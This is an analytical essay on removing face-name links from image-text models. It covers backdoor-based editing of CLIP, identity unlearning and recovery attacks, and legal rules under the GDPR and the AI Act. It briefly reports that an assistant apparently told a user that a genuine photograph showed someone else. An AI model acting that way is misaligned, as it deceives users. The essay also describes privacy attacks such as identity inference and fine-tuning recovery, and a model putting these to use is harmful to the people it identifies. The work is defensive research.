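Changing the data doesn't help with a model that is already trained, but *Defending Our Privacy With Backdoors* describes a way to edit one. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model produce a preset output whenever its input contains a certain trigger. Attackers usually plant backdoors to sabotage a model, but here the trigger is the name or face of the person to be protected, and the output is a neutral meaning. Hintersdorf led both this work and the work on the attack.

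To remove Orrelby's name, the researchers would copy the text encoder and train the copy on ordinary captions, replacing a random word with her name in some of them. "A boat on a lake" might become "A boat Tamsin Orrelby a lake". The copy learns to give this caption the embedding that the original encoder gives to "A boat human a lake". For an image encoder, the researchers paste the person's face into ordinary pictures and train a copy of the encoder to map these pictures to the average embedding of many people's faces.

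Let *M* be the original encoder, *M̃* the copy, and *d* the cosine similarity of two embeddings. Training minimises

$$-\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}d\big(M(x),\tilde M(x)\big)\;-\;\frac{\alpha}{|Z|}\sum_{x\in Z}d\big(\Delta,\tilde M(x)\big)\;+\;\beta\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta\rVert$$

The first term keeps the copy close to the original on ordinary inputs *T*. The middle term pulls the embeddings of inputs *Z*, which contain the name or face, towards the neutral embedding Δ. The last term discourages large changes to the weights *θ*. The numbers α and β set the balance between the terms. The procedure takes minutes and doesn't need the original training data. The name alone is enough to edit the text encoder, and about thirty photographs of the person are enough to edit the image encoder.

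The researchers chose people whom the identity inference attack had found in a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, so the attack's success rate before editing was 100% by design. The table shows the results for the ViT-B/32 model when they removed 64 people at once.

| Test | Original | 64 names removed | 64 faces removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity inference, share of the 64 found | 100% | 0% | 11.6% |
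| ImageNet-V2 (1,000 categories) | 52.5% | 52.4% | 47.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 88.7% | 88.8% | 74.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 68.7% | 68.7% | 44.0% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 65.0% | 65.2% | 61.8% |
| Flowers-102 | 65.9% | 65.7% | 59.8% |
| FaceScrub (naming actors) | 54.0% | 52.7% | 0.2% |

Removing names barely reduced the model's performance. Its accuracy on FaceScrub fell by only 1.3 points, although the 64 people whose names were removed are about 12% of those in the dataset. If the edited model could no longer name any of them, its accuracy would probably have dropped by several points. The researchers may have left the 64 out of this test.

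Removing faces did much more damage. The model lost a third of its accuracy on CIFAR-100, which is unrelated to identity, and nearly all of its ability to name actors, including those not targeted for removal. The researchers suspect that the encoder had too little capacity and unlearned faces in general. They also found that face embeddings have an average similarity of 0.48, compared with 0.30 for captions containing names. This closeness makes it hard to move one face without moving its neighbours.

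The attack still found 11.6% of the 64 people, or about seven, although the model could hardly name anyone. These positives may not be surviving links, because if the edited encoder places every face near the average, each template may produce one name for nearly everyone, and with 21 templates some of those names could belong to the 64. When the researchers edited both encoders, the attack found no one, but the damaged image encoder limited general accuracy.

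Editing names is therefore the easier option, but the researchers expect that a nickname or a famous role could still lead to the person, because the trigger is one particular spelling. An amateur athlete can also have several names. If Orrelby married and some captions call her Tamsin Haldbeck, someone has to think to add that name. More recent methods have not solved this, and *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) still relies on hand-made lists of target words and synonyms for each application.

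The edit may also reveal who asked for it. The researchers reject simple name filters partly because the list of blocked names would have to be distributed with the model. But in the edited model, a caption with a removed name has almost the same embedding as the same caption with "human" in place of the name (their similarity is about 0.99). Someone with the model could test a directory of names to find the ones that give this result. If the original model is public, as this one was, the edit protects people only from those who use the new version.

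### Whether an unlearned person comes back

Research on removing people from models that answer in words, called identity unlearning, has grown quickly. Its main finding is that a model can stop answering one kind of question about a person while still answering others. In *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) invented 60 people with faces, fingerprints, documents and relationships, and trained six openly available models on questions about them. They then used seven methods to try to make the models forget one or five of these people, and asked new kinds of questions.

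Their results for Qwen3-VL-8B with five people to forget include these:

| State of the model | Facts about the five | Identity of the five | Same-person pairs confirmed | Combined clues | Facts about the other 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning the profiles | 8.1% | 13.6% | 0% | 28.9% | 7.7% |
| After learning them | 98.6% | 70.0% | 65.0% | 71.1% | 100% |
| Gradient ascent | 91.9% | 69.1% | 65.0% | 73.3% | 99.4% |
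| MMUnlearner, language weights | 14.3% | 20.0% | 77.5% | 33.3% | 64.0% |
| MMUnlearner, vision weights | 19.5% | 15.5% | 10.0% | 31.1% | 62.8% |
| R2MU | 8.6% | 13.6% | 0% | 35.6% | 8.2% |

Gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the old answers less likely, changed little. R2MU erased the five targets but also almost everything about the other 55. MMUnlearner, which alters only the weights that matter most for the targets, came closest to selective forgetting, but the model also lost more than a third of the facts about people that it was supposed to keep.

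Sun and colleagues stress that relationships and other combined clues still led to the forgotten people after direct questions failed. The evidence for this is weak in the 8B model, which scored 33.3% after unlearning and 28.9% before it had learned anything about these people, a difference of two answers out of 45. The 4B model gives better evidence. After MMUnlearner changed its language weights, it still answered 75.6% of the combined-clue questions correctly, compared with 24.4% for a model that had never learned the profiles.

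The results of the same-person test also need careful interpretation, because every pair showed the same person and the right answer was always yes. In the smallest model, the share of yes answers rose from 42.5% to 92.5% for the forgotten people, but also rose from 34.1% to 73.6% for the others. The rise in both groups looks more like a general tendency to answer yes than a stronger link.

More worryingly, a model that rarely gives a person's attribute after unlearning may still identify the person from that attribute. Sun and colleagues tested both directions separately, using facts that the models had originally known both ways. After unlearning with the language version of MMUnlearner, the 8B model gave the attribute in 4% of cases but still identified the person in 60%. A developer who checked only whether the model would answer "Where does Tamsin Orrelby live?" might wrongly conclude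 that it had forgotten her.

These models learned about invented people from thousands of direct questions, whereas CLIP learns from captions, so the percentages don't apply to links learned from web data. The warning about testing only one kind of question is still relevant.

Other studies tried to recover forgotten identities. In *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025), a small amount of further training restored much of a face recognition model's ability to recognise a forgotten person, and the model's attention returned to the eyes, nose and mouth. Spotter, the method the study proposes, resisted this better than DELETE, an existing method. *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that many methods mainly suppress direct answers instead of removing the association, and that recovery attempts worked against several types of method. Methods that changed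 the image encoder removed identities more thoroughly than those that retrained the whole model.

That finding is awkward for developers because editing the image encoder did the most damage in the backdoor experiments. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) suggests a possible solution for chat-style models. It reports that much of the stored knowledge about identities is in the early and middle layers of the language part, and that editing these layers does little harm to visual processing. CLIP has no such language part, so its developers can't use this method directly.

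Further training can restore a removed link, but only for someone who has the model's weights. It therefore threatens people whose links are in openly released models. If a company keeps its weights private, users can only try to recover the link by asking the model different questions.

### Noise on the outputs

A company that offers a model through an interface can add random noise to the embeddings it returns, without changing the weights. *Membership Inference for Contrastive Pre-training Models with Text-only PII Queries* tried this on planted actors against UMID, its own test that starts from a name, again using the version aided by a private photograph.

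| Training photographs per actor | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.4% | 87.4% |
| 75 | 95.6% | 86.0% |

Guessing would be right half of the time, so the test kept about four-fifths of its advantage over guessing. The researchers set the noise to satisfy differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an output can reveal, with the parameter ε at 1. By the usual formula, the noise in each coordinate must then have a standard deviation nearly five times the size of the change it is meant to hide. If that change were a whole embedding, which has length 1, the noise would hide it and no test could reach 86%, so the guarantee in this experiment must cover a much smaller change.

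UMID is also an odd test of this defence, because it needs the model's weights, and a tester who has them can leave the noise out. The attack with photographs is the more natural threat because it works through an interface.

Noise would probably hurt ordinary users more than that tester. Suppose Orrelby's name scores 0.003 higher than the best distractor on each of her photographs, and the company adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every score. On one photograph, her name outscores that distractor only 58% of the time. A tester who averages the scores over thirty photographs gets the right order 88% of the time. A gardener who has a single picture of a flower, with an equally small gap between the scores of two species, gets the right order only 58% of the time. The paper reports no measurement of how its noise affected the model's other abilities.

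### General recognition and face matching

Experiments so far suggest that a developer can remove face-name links without losing much general recognition, provided the change affects names and not faces. Removing 64 names from CLIP's text encoder lowered accuracy on ImageNet-V2 by 0.05 percentage points, less than the variation between runs, but the loss may not stay negligible for the millions of names in web captions. Blurring faces before training covers everyone at once and lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.5 to 1.3 points, but it left many links in place. Removing 64 faces from the image encoder lowered accuracy by 4.7 points on ImageNet-V2 and by far more on some other tasks, though a larger encoder or a better method might do less damage.

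Face matching can still work after a developer removes the link between names and faces, because it needs only the cosine similarity of two image embeddings and doesn't use the text encoder. Editing only the text encoder therefore leaves every comparison between faces unchanged. Removing names from captions before training changes the image encoder, but the encoder still has to distinguish old people from young ones and smiles from frowns, and those features also help to distinguish individuals.

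Even blurring faces may leave some of this ability. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) searched image classifiers for units that respond mainly to human faces. It found 213 in models trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures and 142, a third fewer, in models trained on pictures with blurred faces. This is only indirect evidence, because responding to faces in general is easier than telling two people apart. Redirecting faces in the image encoder, by contrast, should make the removed people hard to distinguish from one another, because it moves them all towards the same average embedding.

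An operator might therefore still identify Orrelby using a model that has no face-name links, if they have a labelled gallery that includes the picture from her club's website.

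## Should fame decide who may be named?

A developer who can't reliably remove a model's links between faces and names needs a rule about which people it may name. An obvious rule is to allow only famous people, since a film star's name is no secret. This rule assumes that models can identify only famous faces, that naming famous people is fair, and that a system can determine who is famous.

### Do models know only famous faces?

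Fame raises the chance that a model has learned someone's face, but the attack detected about a quarter of the planted actors who had only one captioned picture in the training data. None of the experiments on CLIP found a level of exposure below which the model never links a face to a name. So a rule that only famous people may be named would have to be enforced.

Language models show a similar gradient for written facts. In *What Should LLMs Forget?*, Staufer (2025) tested 15 models on facts about 200 people and found that memorisation increased with people's presence on the web and with model size. The method resembles identity inference. It ranks a true sentence, such as one giving a person's profession, against versions with other professions, and counts the fact as learned if the true version comes first. To allow for lucky guesses, it measures how much more probable a word such as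 "biologist" becomes after the person's name than after "This person", then subtracts a share of the average gain for similar names.

So the claim is wrong for the CLIP models that researchers have tested with planted identities, and the published tests don't settle whether it holds for 2026 assistants. A developer still needs a rule for people who aren't famous.

### Is naming famous people fair?

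The three people in this example are invented. Lucan Verrinder is a film star. Maren Tolliscombe is a town councillor who votes on planning applications, and her picture is on the council's website. Odile Farrowmere is a hospital porter with no named photographs online.

One argument for naming famous people is that it reveals nothing, since most viewers would recognise them anyway. This argument applies to Verrinder but not to Tolliscombe, whom few people outside her town would know. Another argument is that the public should be able to see what powerful people do. That applies better to Tolliscombe, who has a little public power, than to Verrinder, who has none. A developer has to choose which argument to base the rule on, because a rule based on fame would cover different people from one based on public office.

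The setting matters too. If a photograph shows Verrinder leaving a cancer clinic, naming him also reveals information about his health.

American defamation law has the best-known scale of public figures. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court ruled that public officials who sue over a false statement about their official conduct must prove that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. The Court later extended this rule to public figures outside government. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), it distinguished people with pervasive fame, who are public figures for all purposes, from people who step into a particular controversy and are public figures only in connection with it. Private people usually need to prove only carelessness.

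On this scale, Tolliscombe is a public official when a newspaper reports her vote on a car park, but probably not when it reports on her marriage. Her status depends on what the statement is about, and a snapshot of her on a beach contains no statement. Defamation law also deals with false statements, and a model that names her correctly has made a true one. Its term "public figure" is therefore little help to a developer deciding who may be named in a photograph.

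In *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979), a senator had ridiculed the public funding of a scientist's research, which put the scientist in the news. The senator's side argued that the scientist had become a public figure. The Court disagreed, because people accused of defamation can't create a defence by making their target well known. The same reasoning should protect someone whose embarrassing picture has gone viral, even though a system that measured fame by counting web pages would rank that person above most town councillors.

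The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no separate category for public figures. It protects any information about an identifiable person, even after it is published. Many American privacy laws are more permissive. Hong and colleagues argue that lawmakers should rethink the idea of "publicly available" information to limit indiscriminate scraping.

A company that processes personal data without consent usually relies on its legitimate interests, which it must weigh against the interests of the people concerned. In its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, lists factors that may affect this balance. These include whether the data were public, what privacy settings the source offered, and whether people know their data are online at all. Tamsin Orrelby, for example,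 may not know that her club's secretary typed her name into a web page.

A role in public life affects this weighing but doesn't settle it. In the 2014 *Google Spain* case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people can have certain results removed from searches for their name, unless something such as their role in public life gives the public a stronger interest in finding those results. The kind of information also matters in practice. According to Staufer, Google receives about 47,000 requests a month to remove particular pages, 84% of them from private individuals. Its approval rates range from 3.4% to 34.4% in categories such as political and professional information, and from 48.2% to 96.8% in more sensitive categories, such as addresses and ethnicity.

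European law is stricter still about naming people from their faces. When a system processes a face to identify someone, the result is biometric data, and a legitimate interest alone is not enough to justify the processing. The company must also meet one of a separate list of conditions, such as that the person has given explicit consent or has "manifestly" made the data public. The EDPB points out that data can be publicly accessible without the person having manifestly made it public. Verrinder did not publish the photographers' pictures of him outside the clinic. Even when he posts a portrait himself, he probably does not mean for companies to turn it into a biometric template.

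In the EU, a company that names film stars from their faces needs a legal justification beyond their fame. Journalists have more freedom, because the GDPR requires member states to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression.

### Can a system tell who is famous?

An assistant has to work out who someone is before it can decide whether they are famous. Suppose a user uploads a snapshot of Farrowmere, a private person. The assistant compares her face with the names it has learned, takes the best match, checks whether that name is famous, and answers or declines. Even if it declines, it has already tried to identify her, which is part of what the rule should prevent.

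The check also applies to the guessed name, not to the person in the picture. It stops the assistant from misidentifying Farrowmere as another hospital porter, but not from misidentifying her as a film star.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an assistant receives a million photographs, of which 10,000 show famous people. It recognises 80% of the famous people and mistakes 0.5% of everyone else for a celebrity. It then gives 8,000 right names and 4,950 wrong ones, so 38% of the names it gives are wrong, and every wrong name is a famous one. Cutting the 0.5% error rate tenfold would lower the share of wrong names to about 6%, but 495 people would still be given somebody else's name, which could do real harm if the picture shows a fight or a dating profile.

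A developer might try to avoid this circularity by judging fame from the picture itself. A red carpet and a row of press photographers suggest a celebrity, but the person in the picture may be a guest or a security guard. Tolliscombe's official portrait would contain no such clues. The developer could instead treat a strong face-name link as a sign of fame, since links tend to strengthen with the number of pictures. But that would measure how often a person appears in the training data, and someone can appear often because of one viral incident.

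Another problem is that selective refusals can reveal whom the model recognises. Imagine an assistant that has learned the faces of 5% of private people. It should reply "I can't name private individuals" when it recognises one of them, and "I don't know who this is" otherwise. In practice, it gives the first reply for 90% of the private people it recognises and, by mistake, for 2% of those it doesn't. Among 1,000 private people, that is 45 of the 50 it recognises and 19 of the other 950. A user who sees this reply doesn't learn the name, but can conclude that there is about a 70% chance that the model recognises the person, up from 5%, which is the kind of information an identity inference attack looks for.

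The remedy is to give the same reply in both cases. The reply "I name people from their faces only if they are well-known public figures" is true whether or not the assistant has recognised Farrowmere. This reply is also more honest than telling the user that a genuine photograph shows someone else, as GPT-5.6 apparently did.

People who want to be left out may have to hand over the same data they want removed. If Orrelby asks a company to remove her data, the company may reply that it can't tell which data are hers. Under the GDPR, she may then supply more information to help the company find her, as France's data protection authority, the CNIL, explains in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights*. For a face-name link, the useful information is a photograph and her name, which is the pair she wants the company to forget. A company that received many such requests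 would end up with a collection of labelled photographs of people who value their privacy.

### Four rules for three people

The next table compares a fame rule with three alternatives, assuming that the system follows each rule as well as it can.

| Rule | Film star | Town councillor | Private person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | No name | No name | No name |
| Name public figures | Name, if recognised | Depends on whether "public" means famous or holding office | No name, except a celebrity's by mistake |
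| Name people on an approved list | Name, if listed | Name, if someone has listed her | No name, except a listed person's by mistake |
| Name people who consent | Name, if he has agreed | Name, if she has agreed | Name, if she has agreed |

The simplest rule is to refuse to name anyone, and some companies have adopted it for their assistants. The assistant then doesn't have to identify someone to decide whether it may name them, and a consistent refusal reveals nothing about which faces it has learned. Private and semi-private people get the same protection as celebrities.

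The rule puts blind people at a serious disadvantage. A sighted newspaper reader can recognise the prime minister at a podium, while a blind reader gets only a description of a grey-haired man in a suit. The assistant can help by reading out captions and name badges, which doesn't require face recognition, but many pictures have neither. The rule can also make archives harder to search.

Naming public figures would give blind readers much of what sighted readers already have. It would also help people check whether a widely shared picture shows the politician it is supposed to show. But an assistant's answer is least reliable when someone has altered the picture. The models that Bao and colleagues tested often named a public figure whose face was no longer in the photograph, because they recognised the scene. A journalist who already has a name in mind can do better by using face matching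 to compare the face with verified photographs of that person. The public-figure rule also reduces privacy because the system has to try to identify everyone, and the rule is subject to the lookalike errors and vague boundaries described above.

An approved list makes the boundary explicit. People can inspect the list, dispute an entry, and see whether it contains heads of government only or every town councillor. The length of the list matters, because each added person is someone else for whom the system can mistake a stranger. If a stranger has a chance *q* of being taken for any one person on the list, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match among *L* people is

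$$1-(1-q)^L$$

With a *q* of one in ten million, this is 0.01% for a list of 1,000 people, 1% for 100,000 and 9.5% for a million. Such lists can grow, as Microsoft's collection of "celebrities" did when it came to include journalists and privacy researchers.

A developer can also apply the list before training, by removing every other name from the captions. This largely avoids the circle, because the software compares names as text and doesn't analyse faces. Some unlisted people's names would stay in the captions because they match a name on the list, and lookalikes would remain a problem. This still seems better than training on every name and then instructing the finished assistant not to name unlisted people, although nobody appears to have tested it on an image-text model.

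Naming only people who consent respects each person's choice, whether or not they are famous. This approach suits a blind person who wants to know which friend has just walked into a café. Thirty friends could each provide a photograph, and the user's phone could compare faces with those photographs. With so few people to match against, false matches would be rare, and the photographs would never have to leave the phone. The GDPR exempts purely personal and household activities. This exemption may cover the user, but it does not automatically cover the company that supplies the software.

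Consent works less well as a general rule. The system still has to analyse the face of everyone who passes the camera, including people who never agreed. Tolliscombe could avoid scrutiny at a public meeting by refusing consent. Consent to being named by an assistant is also different from consent to having one's pictures used in training, which companies rarely ask for.

An assistant could combine these rules by refusing by default, naming holders of high office from a short published list, and recognising friends whom the user has enrolled with their agreement. That would serve blind users better than a blanket refusal and expose private people less than an open-ended fame rule. The assistant would probably not name Tolliscombe, but anyone who wants to know how she voted can look up her name on the council's website.

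### When a model counts as personal data

A rule about an assistant's answers does not settle whether the GDPR applies to the underlying model. The GDPR does not cover anonymous information, so some developers may want to argue that their weights are anonymous.

Regulators have disagreed about whether a model contains personal data. According to Staufer, the data protection authorities of Hamburg and Denmark contended that language models store statistical relations between pieces of words, not personal data. In December 2024, the EDPB accepted that a model consists of numbers, but considered what someone could get out of it. Under its approach, a developer can call a model anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the likelihood that someone could obtain such data through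 queries, whether on purpose or by accident. The assessment has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

The standard applies to "any data subject", with no exception for famous people. If users can get Verrinder's name from a model by giving it his photograph, it is no defence that he is a film star or that the model cannot name porters. A claim of anonymity looks very hard to defend for a CLIP model from which Webster and Furon extracted thousands of names.

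An identity inference attack is less direct evidence, because the tester already knows the name. The EDPB nevertheless includes membership inference among the attacks that developers should test against, and its reading list includes the paper in which Zhang and colleagues argue that such attacks can't prove what a model was trained on. Their objection matters less here than in a lawsuit, because a regulator is asking what people can obtain from a model. A reliable answer to "whose face is this?" therefore counts regardless of its exact source.

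A failed attack proves much less than a successful one. The EDPB warns that passing a test is evidence only of resistance to the attack used. A test can also miss people by chance. If a model would name one person in 1,000, a developer who tests 300 people at random has a 74% chance (0.999<sup>300</sup>) of finding none of them, even though the model could name about a thousand people in a million. Testing only celebrities would be no better as evidence about people like Orrelby.

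The burden of proof favours Orrelby more than it would in a lawsuit where she had to show that a company trained on her pictures. The developer has to document its tests and precautions. If a regulator can't confirm from the documents that the measures worked, it can conclude that the developer has failed its duty to demonstrate compliance.

The CNIL turned this into practical advice for developers in recommendations announced in July 2025 (CNIL, 2025). The English version, *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (CNIL, 2026), lists warning signs that a model may have memorised personal data. They include names and facial photographs in the training data, rare or duplicated items, and published attacks that succeeded on similar models. An image-text model trained on unfiltered web pages shows all of these signs, so its developer would have to test it. The CNIL recommends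 starting with easy attacks and moving on to harder ones. *PANAME* (CNIL, 2025) describes a joint project to build a tool for such tests.

The CNIL also accepts that a system can be anonymous even if the model inside it is not. If users can't access the weights, and the system's filters make the likelihood of extraction insignificant, use of the system may fall outside the GDPR. The provider must always test this by attacking the system. A chat assistant that refuses to name people could qualify, but only if its refusals have been tested, since Webster and Furon got the right name from GPT-4o for about half of their test subjects. Developers who release their weights can't take this route.

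If someone extracts personal data from a model that its provider declared anonymous, the provider may have to report a data breach within 72 hours. The CNIL can also require the provider to retrain or remove the model. The provider may escape blame if its analysis was careful and the attack was new and unforeseeable.

In July 2026 the EDPB published draft guidelines on anonymisation, which are open for consultation until 30 October. Under the draft, the same information can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, as Mondaq's *Think your data is anonymous?* (2026) explains. Most people who could meet Orrelby could photograph her with a phone, so a company's argument that its weights are anonymous to anyone without her photograph would apply to few of them. One of the draft's three criteria, summarised in Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Anonymous Data, Web Scraping,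 and Blockchain*, is that nobody should be able to link a person's record to another record about them in a different dataset. Connecting a snapshot with a name comes close to such linking.

A separate reform could change the definition of personal data. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 that pseudonymised data should not count as personal for an organisation that can't identify the people in it, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The EU's member states resisted, and Noerr's *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line* describes the positions as still far apart in June 2026.

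Another EDPB draft, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), covers data collection. It recommends that companies define precisely what they want, exclude websites that typically contain certain kinds of data, and filter or pseudonymise what they have collected. National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) objects that a company can't know in advance what an untargeted crawl will collect. That is a fair criticism of rules for the crawl itself, but it has less force against filtering captions, because a company can search them for names after collecting the data and before training the model.

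### The European ban on scraping faces

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the sale or use of AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or security cameras. The ban makes no exception for famous faces, but in most cases it probably does not apply to training a model like CLIP.

The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* define a database as a collection of data organised for rapid search and retrieval by a computer. A facial recognition database must let someone match a new face against the faces in it, though it may have other purposes. A model's weights contain no stored photographs to match against, so they fit the definition badly. The guidelines also exclude scraping that involves no AI system, and a simple crawler that copies image addresses and alt-text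 may not be an AI system.

The training set is a harder case. The Commission's guidelines exclude from the ban collections of faces for training or testing models "where the persons are not identified". Web captions often do identify people, so a dataset of captioned portraits may not qualify. If a company also computed an embedding for every picture and let users search by face, the dataset would look more like the kind of database the ban covers. Courts could read the law differently, since the guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*.

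The clearest target of the ban is a company that gathers faces from social media and lets customers search them. Clearview AI built such a service, and European regulators fined it under the GDPR before the ban existed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists fines of €20 million each in Italy and France in 2022, and €30 million in the Netherlands in 2024. It also finds a possible gap, because the ban covers creating and expanding a database but does not seem to cover using one that already existed. The Commission replies in effect that data protection law governs those older databases.

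### Names that no model stored

Even a model with no face-name links can help identify Orrelby if it can search the web. A face search engine compares a stranger's snapshot of her with pictures it has indexed and returns the regatta page, where her name is in the caption. A single named photograph is enough, so her lack of fame protects her much less than it does against a model that has to learn her name in training.

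The AI Act's ban may not cover this kind of search. When a system receives one person's picture and looks for matches online, the Commission treats this as targeted scraping, which the ban allows. It also doubts whether the matches would form a database. The GDPR still applies to the company that runs the search.

A chat assistant with web access may be able to identify someone without comparing faces. It could read the club's name on Orrelby's jacket and the date on a banner, then look up who won the women's single sculls that day. Removing every face-name link and forbidding face matching would not prevent this. Only a rule about the result would, such as one against naming a private person in a photograph by any method. The assistant can apply such a rule more easily after a search, when it can see whether it has found a film star's biography or a rowing club's results. But by then the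 search may have sent Orrelby's picture to another company.

The fact that search can do the same job does not make stored links harmless. If the club removes Orrelby's name from its page, a search engine can update its index, and she can ask the engine to drop the result. A company can also log searches, limit them or switch the tool off. Removing what a trained model has learned is much harder, as the EDPB acknowledges in the scraping guidelines that National Law Review discusses. Once people have downloaded an open model, its developer cannot recall the copies or see whose photographs they test.
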